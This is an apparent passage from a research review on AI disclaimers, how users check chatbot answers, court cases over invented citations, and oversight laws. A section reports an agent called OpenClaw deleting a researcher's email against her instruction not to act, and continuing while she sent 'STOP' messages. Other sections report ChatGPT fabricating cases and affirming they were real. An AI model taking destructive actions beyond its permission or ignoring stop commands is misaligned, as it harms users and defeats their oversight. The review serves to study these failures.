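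Results for medical images vary even more, so no single percentage describes how often AI warns people about medical answers. Zhang and colleagues found warnings in 28% of 50 answers about five imaging cases. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* tested GPT-4o on hip X-rays of children with cerebral palsy and found an explicit disclaimer in 96.9% of its answers. Sharma and colleagues found disclaimers in 11.7%, 1.7% and 0% of answers about mammograms from successive 2024 versions of GPT-4o. The last two studies both used fairly strict definitions, so the difference between them probably comes from the model version, the type of image or the wording of the question.

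### Whether the warnings fall on the right answers

Disclaimers could help users tell good answers from bad ones if models added them mainly to answers likely to be wrong. The little evidence on this is discouraging. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* compared how often each of ten invented eye emergencies led to potentially harmful answers with how often it led to disclaimers. For DeepSeek R1, the two rates were almost unrelated. In *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy*, warnings differed between chatbots and clustered around certain dates, which suggests they depended more on changes to the software than on the patient's complaint.

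Advice to see a doctor seems better targeted, at least to the seriousness of the symptoms. Reis and colleagues had a doctor and a psychologist rate the urgency of each query, and graded the advice in the 908 answers. Of the 160 answers to high-urgency queries, 156 told the user outright to see a professional. But their counts imply that at least 177 of the 308 answers to low-urgency queries did the same, even though the raters thought online advice was enough to start with for these queries. A user who noticed this might start to ignore the advice, as doctors override drug alerts that are often needless.

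The models were more selective in telling people to get help urgently. Only 15 of 213 such answers went to low-urgency queries, so "go to the emergency department" was more informative than "make an appointment". Even this advice concerns the symptoms and doesn't indicate whether the rest of the answer is correct. It also depends on the model recognizing the emergency. The chatbot that told someone with symptoms of a brain hemorrhage to lie down would have given that person no urgent advice.

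### Where Google puts its health warning

Google's AI Overviews appear above ordinary search results, so people can read medical advice from an AI without choosing to use a chatbot. Google has said the summaries tell people when it is important to seek expert advice or verify the information. The Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, a Guardian article from February 2026, reports that users saw no disclaimer with the first part of the summary. They had to click "Show more" and go to the end of the additional text, where a notice in smaller, lighter type told them to consult a professional and that "AI responses may include mistakes."

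Google did not dispute the placement of the notice. A spokesperson said the summaries' main text often mentions seeking medical attention when appropriate. That may well be true, since recent models usually do this, but advising people to seek medical attention is different from warning them that the summary may be wrong. Neither the newspaper nor Google gave figures for how many people click "Show more", so it is unclear how many see the notice.

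Sonali Sharma, who led the study of disclaimers, told the newspaper that a summary at the top of the page reassures people and discourages them from reading further. Tom Bishop of the blood cancer charity Anthony Nolan wanted the disclaimer to come first, in the same font size. This would help, since people can't respond to a notice they never see, but probably only a little, because ChatGPT's standard warning had no clear effect on medical students even when researchers displayed it prominently.

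In January 2026, Google also removed its AI summaries for two searches about the normal range of liver tests after the Guardian found misleading information, according to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare*. Removing the summaries protects people who would never have read a warning, but only on those searches. Common Sense Media's *Google Search* reports that users under 18 get more frequent reminders that AI answers can contain mistakes. These may reach more teenagers, but they also give teenagers more chances to get used to the message.

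### How users reply to a chatbot's answer

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin looked for visible doubt in 489,283 pairs of messages, each a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. The pairs came from 98,007 English-language conversations. Nearly two-thirds were from ShareChat, a collection of conversations that people had shared publicly from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. The rest were from WildChat, whose users had agreed to let researchers collect their conversations with ChatGPT models.

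A language model labeled the users' replies. It set aside pairs in which the answer contained nothing to check or the reply did not engage with it, which left 368,644. It then sorted these replies into three groups:

- **Accepting** replies carried on without visible doubt.
- **Checking** replies asked for evidence, reasons or confirmation, for example "Are you sure?"
- **Challenging** replies disputed the answer, corrected it or proposed an alternative.

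Users questioned the answer, by checking or challenging it, in 28.7% of these replies. The share was 30.3% in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat.

The labels contain errors. A human reviewer agreed with 81% of the "accepting" labels in a sample, 89% of the "checking" labels and 92% of the "challenging" labels. Depending on what the mistaken labels should have been, the true share could be from about 26% to 40%. Only one person reviewed the sample, so it is unclear how often two people would agree on the labels.

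Conversations varied widely around this average. In the most skeptical tenth of those with at least five usable replies, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. These conversations made up 14.0% of those that began with a request for technical help and 12.4% of those that began with a search for information, but only 5.2% of those about writing. This may be because technical errors are easier to notice. A user can see that code doesn't run but may have to look up a date in an essay to find that it is false.

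Users who had just questioned one answer were more likely to question the next. Most of this pattern remained when Biswas and Lin shuffled the order of replies within each conversation, so it arose mainly because some conversations contained more questioning throughout than others. This resembles the experiments in which some people opened every source and others opened none.

### Appeals to evidence without a link

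Of the 368,644 answers, 31.9% referred to an outside authority such as research, reports or experts, but only 1.33% contained a written web address. A phrase such as "research suggests" makes an answer sound supported but gives the user no link to open. In experiments, even random or invented citations raised trust. Vague appeals to research may do the same, although the logs can't show this.

The ratio of 24 to 1 is probably too high. In a small check, a human reviewer judged that the software detecting these phrases was right about two-thirds of the time. Correcting for that lowers the share to about 21% and the ratio to 16 to 1. The saved conversations also leave out some of what appeared on screen. The records from ChatGPT and Gemini have no separate field for sources, so users may have seen links that the researchers could not.

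### Doubt after hedges, disclaimers and refusals

Biswas and Lin then compared how people replied to answers with and without certain features. The table shows relative risk ratios. The 1.47 for disclaimers, for example, means that the ratio of checking replies to accepting ones was 47% higher when the answer had a disclaimer. The comparison accounts for the conversation's topic and purpose, the answer's length and position in the conversation, and the model.

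| Feature of the answer | Checking compared with accepting | Challenging compared with accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Expression of uncertainty | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Appeal to outside authority | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Suggestion to verify | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Disclaimer | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| Refusal | 1.83 | 2.09 |

Expressions of uncertainty had the weakest association with doubt. They may be too common to stand out, since the researchers detected them in 62% of Grok's answers. Uncertainty was still the only feature whose association clearly differed between the two kinds of doubt, and it was slightly more associated with checking than with challenging. The pattern was stronger in technical help conversations, where hedged answers drew somewhat more checking (1.08) and less challenging (0.86). Checking is a reasonable response to a hedged answer such as "this may be a driver problem".

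"Disclaimer" here means a statement in the answer about its limits or conditions. The study can't measure the effect of a fixed notice under every answer, because there are no answers without the notice to compare.

Users showed the most doubt after refusals, but those who object to a refusal may just want the answer they asked for. When people were looking for information, the ratio after a refusal was 2.93 for challenging and 1.83 for checking. This fits the earlier finding that people dislike refusals, but it is weak evidence of whether refusals make them more careful with other answers.

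### What the logs cannot show

These associations don't show that the feature caused the doubt. Models may add disclaimers to answers that people would question anyway because the topic is difficult or risky. A user's earlier objection may also prompt the model to hedge its next answer. Biswas and Lin examined one feature at a time, so an answer with a disclaimer may also have contained a refusal or a suggestion to see an expert.

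The logs also don't record which answers were wrong, so the 28.7% figure, like the approval rate for permission prompts, can't show whether those were the ones users doubted. A reply counts as challenging even if the user's correction is mistaken.

Chat logs don't record checks that users make outside the conversation. Someone who confirms an answer on a hospital's website and then asks a follow-up question counts as accepting the answer. Asking "Are you sure?" counts as checking, even though the user is asking the same system that may have made the mistake.

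Researchers also can't see what people did with the answers. In *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, Menczer (2026) argues that when AI health advice causes harm, no record of it exists outside the platform and independent researchers can't measure the consequences.

### What users say about confidence and checking

Interviews and surveys can cover what people do outside the chat, if people remember and report it accurately. In March 2025, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI at least weekly. All eight thought it would help to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what confidence meant, and several changed their interpretation during the interview.

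Interviewees thought a confidence figure could mean the chance that the answer was right, the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. Someone who took "85% confident" to mean the share that was accurate might look for the one false entry in a list of side effects. A figure for how closely the answer followed its source wouldn't show whether the source was reliable. One interviewee thought high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked the answer, and said she wouldn't need to. The same accurate figure could therefore lead one person to check and another to stop checking.

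Most of the eight interviewees preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence" because numbers seemed more exact. But in the researchers' later experiment, people trusted chatbots slightly less when confidence was shown as a percentage than when it was shown as a plain label. Interviewees also wanted sources, though one admitted she probably wouldn't check them if she was in a rush, and another had followed links to websites that did not exist. They liked seeing the relevant excerpt beside the claim, which would save them from searching a whole page.

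In May 2025, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used an AI chatbot at least monthly. Of these, 947 said they verified answers some of the time, 39 said they never did, and 14 said they always did. The survey asked how often people took each of seven steps to verify answers, from "never" to "always", so the 947 probably include both people who check often and people who occasionally mention an answer to a friend.

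The most common steps were searching online, looking at the AI's sources and reading what others had said about the topic. The least common were asking the AI for a confidence rating and comparing several chatbots. Yet 79% said it was important to know when an AI was not confident about health advice, and 77% said the same of legal matters. Asking a chatbot how confident it is may not help much, since chatbots are often overconfident.

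More than half of respondents said they double-checked answers to make sure their own information was accurate (58.5%) or before passing it on (52.2%). Fewer said they did so for important or high-stakes subjects (38.9%). On a five-point scale, respondents leaned slightly toward agreeing that they often double-checked (3.41), but were close to neutral on whether they assumed answers were accurate unless proven otherwise (3.10) and whether fact-checking took too much time (2.92).

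Almost all respondents (95.4%) were at least somewhat confident that they could judge whether an answer was accurate, and 81% said they had received a false or inaccurate one in the past month. Respondents could only report the errors they noticed, so the 81% figure doesn't measure how many they missed. In the experiment by the same researchers, people rated wrong answers almost as accurate as right ones.

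Americans seem to trust AI health information moderately. EMARKETER's *AI Overviews stumble on some health queries* reports an Annenberg center survey in which 55% called AI Overviews somewhat reliable for health questions and 8% called them very reliable. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites the same total, 63%, for people who find AI health information at least somewhat reliable. Menczer cites an early-2026 survey about why US adults turn to AI for health advice, in which 65% mentioned quick answers and 36% mentioned privacy. People who use a chatbot to save time have a reason not to spend that time checking its answers.

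### Stated and observed checking

The 95% and 29% figures from these studies can't be compared directly, because the first is the share of people who say they check answers and the second is the share of replies that were checked. If 1,000 people each read 20 answers and check one, all 1,000 can truthfully say that they sometimes check, although they have checked only 5% of the answers.

The two figures also cover different kinds of behavior. Survey respondents said they mostly checked answers by searching online or looking at sources, and neither appears in the chat logs. The logs do include requests for confirmation, but the closest behavior in the survey, asking the AI for a confidence rating, was among the least common. People may therefore check more answers than the logs show. But many challenging replies may involve no checking, as when a user who already knows the answer writes "No,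 my sister is older than me."

The survey and the logs also draw on different people. The survey covered regular users in the United States, while the logs contain conversations that people chose to share or let researchers collect. Some people may share conversations because the chatbot made a funny mistake, which would raise the proportion of challenges in ShareChat.

Experiments that record clicks are a better test of what people say about checking sources, because they measure the behavior people report. People rarely looked at citations in the experiment by Ding and colleagues, and most participants in the one by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues never opened a source. These results show that someone who says she sometimes looks at sources may still leave most of them unopened. They don't prove that survey respondents exaggerate, because the participants answered only a few questions and had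 less reason to check than someone with a real medical or legal problem.

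## Court cases, an agent incident and laws that rely on human checking

Court records sometimes show why someone accepted a particular wrong answer, because judges can make people explain themselves under oath. Chat logs and surveys rarely show this. However, court records can't show how common over-reliance is.

### The lawyers who cited invented cases

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a serving cart, and Avianca replied that he had sued too late. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted precedents showing that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline. His firm's research service had limited access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT for the first time, thinking it was "like a super search engine". He asked for cases that supported his argument, then for more, and ChatGPT generated fake ones.

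Judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) describes several checks that failed. Schwartz looked for the full text of one decision, "Varghese", and couldn't find it. He testified that he thought ChatGPT "could not possibly be fabricating cases on its own", so he assumed that missing cases were unpublished or hard to access. He had also confirmed that two of ChatGPT's other cases were real. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief after reading it only for style, because he trusted Schwartz, whom he had worked with for more than 25 years.

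Avianca's lawyers then reported that they couldn't find most of the cases, and the judge ordered copies. Schwartz supplied excerpts that ChatGPT had written. In one of them, "Varghese", a lawsuit over one man's death turned into another man's complaint about an overbooked flight. Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether "Varghese" was real, and it answered yes.

A reminder to check would have done little for someone who had already searched for a case, found nothing and explained that away. He needed to know that a chatbot can invent a whole court decision. He could then have concluded from the empty search that the case probably did not exist.

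But trust explains only part of what happened. It is unclear from Schwartz's testimony whether he searched for "Varghese" before the first filing or only before sending the excerpts. Castel rejected Schwartz's claim that he still couldn't imagine the cases were invented, even after the court had failed to find them. Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, and wrote that the record would look quite different if they had admitted the problem promptly. He fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in total and ordered them to write to the judges named as having written the fake opinions.

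### The airline and its chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for travel after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that customers could apply within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued, even if they had already traveled, but the airline did not allow applications after travel.

The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct rule. According to a note by the law firm Lerners, Moffatt did not open it. Moffatt did phone the airline to ask how large the discount would be, but there is no evidence that the call covered applying for the discount after the trip.

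In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Christopher Rivers of a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for wrong information its chatbot gave a customer. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The airline also argued that the right information was elsewhere on its site. Rivers answered that customers had no reason to think one part of the site more trustworthy than another, or to check one against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, including interest and fees.

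Responsibility depended on each person's role. Schwartz had a professional duty to check what he filed. The airline owed Moffatt reasonable care as a customer, and providing a source link did not shift the duty to check onto him.

Blanchard and colleagues conclude from *Moffatt* that disclosing the risk of error gives organizations only limited protection. The decision supports this only indirectly, because it mentions no warning that the chatbot could be wrong. Another tribunal might decide differently if a customer had ignored a clear warning beside the answer. Air Canada didn't submit the contract terms it relied on, so the decision doesn't settle whether such terms could protect a company.

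### Counting filings with invented material

After *Mata*, Willison hoped the publicity would "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake. In *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), he called that assumption naive. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, plus some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the worldwide total at about 712 in late December 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) put it at 2,334 by November 23, 2026.

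The quarterly figures for 2026 appear to be falling, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools. He also thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered.

The decline may be smaller than it appears, because decisions can take months to enter the database. Excluding 2026 cases, the database now holds 944, about a third more than it held in late December 2025. If the third-quarter figure also grew by a third, it would reach about 500. Earlier quarters may grow too, so it is too soon to tell how much of the decline is real.

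Even a complete count would not show how often AI use leads to invented cases in court filings. Vaquill, which sells legal data, analyzed the database in October and found that people representing themselves accounted for 885 of its 1,492 American cases. Cases involving American lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026. Over the same period, more lawyers used AI, and more judges and opponents knew to look for invented cases. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

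The rise shows that years of publicity have not stopped the problem, even among professionals with a duty to check. Warnings may still have some effect, because nobody knows how many invented cases lawyers caught before filing. A real decline wouldn't show that people had become better at checking, because if models invent fewer cases, even people who never check will file fewer of them.

Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) describes a much broader study, covering millions of filings from 2015 to 2025. It found no spike in invalid citations. Roughly 6% were defective in every year, including the years before chatbots became common. Several thousand invented citations could go unnoticed among so many human errors. The researchers found it remarkably hard to distinguish AI-invented citations from human mistakes, so their result can't prove that AI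 errors are rare.

### Penalties and second readers

Most penalties are modest. Vaquill found a dollar figure in 158 of the 587 American cases involving lawyers. The median was $3,000 and the maximum was $110,204.38, amounts that include both fines and payments for the other side's legal fees. About a fifth of the 587 cases led to a professional sanction.

Some recent penalties are heavier. In June 2026, a federal appeals court suspended lawyers from practicing before it for six months and fined them $2,500 each, but wrote that it might have been more lenient if they had disclosed their AI use and apologized. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge ended a case as a sanction, then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the problem. In Canada, a lawyer had to pay $31,150 in costs, according to Law Times'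 *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026). Because courts also punish evasion, the size of a penalty is a poor measure of how badly someone misjudged the AI.

The errors extend beyond precedents and beyond people who chose to use a chatbot. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes invented police testimony. A British prosecutor cited an invented case that apparently came from an AI response to an internet search, according to a Guardian report quoted in guestposter's *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026).

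A second reader doesn't always catch false citations. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a local lawyer received a brief at the last minute and missed its false citations. Charlotin's database records that both a prosecutor and a judge relied on invented precedents in a Georgia murder case. The state's supreme court threw out the trial court's order and sent the case back.

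Specialized tools may also create false confidence. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research in which legal AI tools that draw on retrieved documents still gave false information 17% to 33% of the time. A lawyer who has learned to distrust ChatGPT may still trust a product from a legal publisher.

### An instruction that nothing enforced

In February 2026, an AI agent called OpenClaw began deleting email from the inbox of Summer Yue, who leads alignment and safety research at Meta. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to". Willison describes screenshots that show her sending increasingly urgent messages over about three minutes, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW", while the agent kept running commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

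Yue believes the agent failed because it lost her instruction during compaction, in which an agent shortens the record of its earlier work to make room for more. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger this process. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* reports that the agent had earned her trust by working well on a small "toy" inbox. Her trust was based on evidence, but the toy inbox was too small to trigger compaction.

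Yue called it a "rookie mistake" (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). The mistake is easy to make because an agent that asks before acting looks the same whether software forces it to ask or it is only following an instruction. A permission prompt enforced by separate software would still have appeared after the agent lost the instruction. Yue might have approved a bad deletion anyway, as users approve most requests, but she would have had the chance to refuse it.

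Yan built software of this kind, which intercepts an agent's requests and applies the user's rules before any action is taken. The software has to work out what each tool does from the tool's description. On 100 tools it had not seen before, it identified the main type of action 90% of the time but produced exactly the same labels as human reviewers only 69% of the time. If it failed to recognize that a tool deletes things, a rule against deleting might not apply to that tool. Designers therefore need to test both how well the software classifies actions and whether it enforces the rules.

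### Human review in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and some medical devices. The people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output, override it and stop the system. Providers must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on that output.

Laws rarely name this problem, but being aware of it may not be enough. The doctors in Pakistan had AI training and still did worse with flawed suggestions. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce and doesn't adequately address the design and working conditions that contribute to the bias. For example, an employer could train its reviewers but give them only 30 seconds per application.

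In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that requiring it can make faulty systems seem acceptable. He wants agencies to show that oversight works before they use a system. One way to show this would be to give reviewers a realistic mix of right and wrong outputs and measure how many of each they accept.

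For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate confirmation is important because LoDuca's signature added no protection when he trusted Schwartz.

Article 50 mainly concerns disclosure. Companies must design chatbots so that people know they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious, and deepfakes generally need a label. Companies don't have to tell users which answers are likely to be wrong, so the article does little to help users decide when to rely on a chatbot.

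The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the starting date for Articles 14 and 50, and Article 50's duty to inform chatbot users kept that date. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, delays Article 14 to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

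### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

Some American states go further for companion chatbots, which are designed for friendship, romance or emotional support. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a notice telling users that they are not communicating with a human. It requires this notice at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours in a long interaction. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. If the company knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

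Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2026 that such reminders could fail or do harm. Most people who seek out a companion chatbot already know it isn't a person, so they learn nothing new from the reminder. Being reminded that their main source of support isn't a person could also make an isolated user feel worse.

*Too Human and Not Human Enough* (Laestadius et al., 2022) provides some evidence for parts of this argument. The study analyzed 582 Reddit posts about the companion chatbot Replika and found people who were emotionally dependent on it. Some felt they had to look after its needs, although they were posting in a forum about an AI product. The posts can't show how common such dependence is, but they show that people can become attached to something they know is a machine.

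Knowing that a chatbot is a machine may even encourage people to confide in it. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), by Lucas and colleagues, people who believed a computer controlled their on-screen interviewer were less afraid of revealing personal information than those who believed a human did. This could help someone who is too ashamed to talk to a person, or it could deepen their dependence on the chatbot.

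Neither study tested the reminders that these laws require, so the harm is plausible but there is no direct evidence for it. The benefits of repeating the notice are also uncertain. People may stop paying attention to it, as they do with other repeated warnings, though a suggestion to take a break could still interrupt a very long session.

There is a good case for an initial notice even if it changes nobody's behavior. People are entitled to know whether they are talking to a person, and some, especially children, may not know. A company shouldn't profit from letting users believe its chatbot is human, and a legal duty gives regulators a clear violation to act on when a company hides that it isn't. These reasons support telling people plainly at the start and answering honestly if they ask. Repeating the notice every three hours needs a different justification, because its purpose is to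 change how people who already know use the chatbot.
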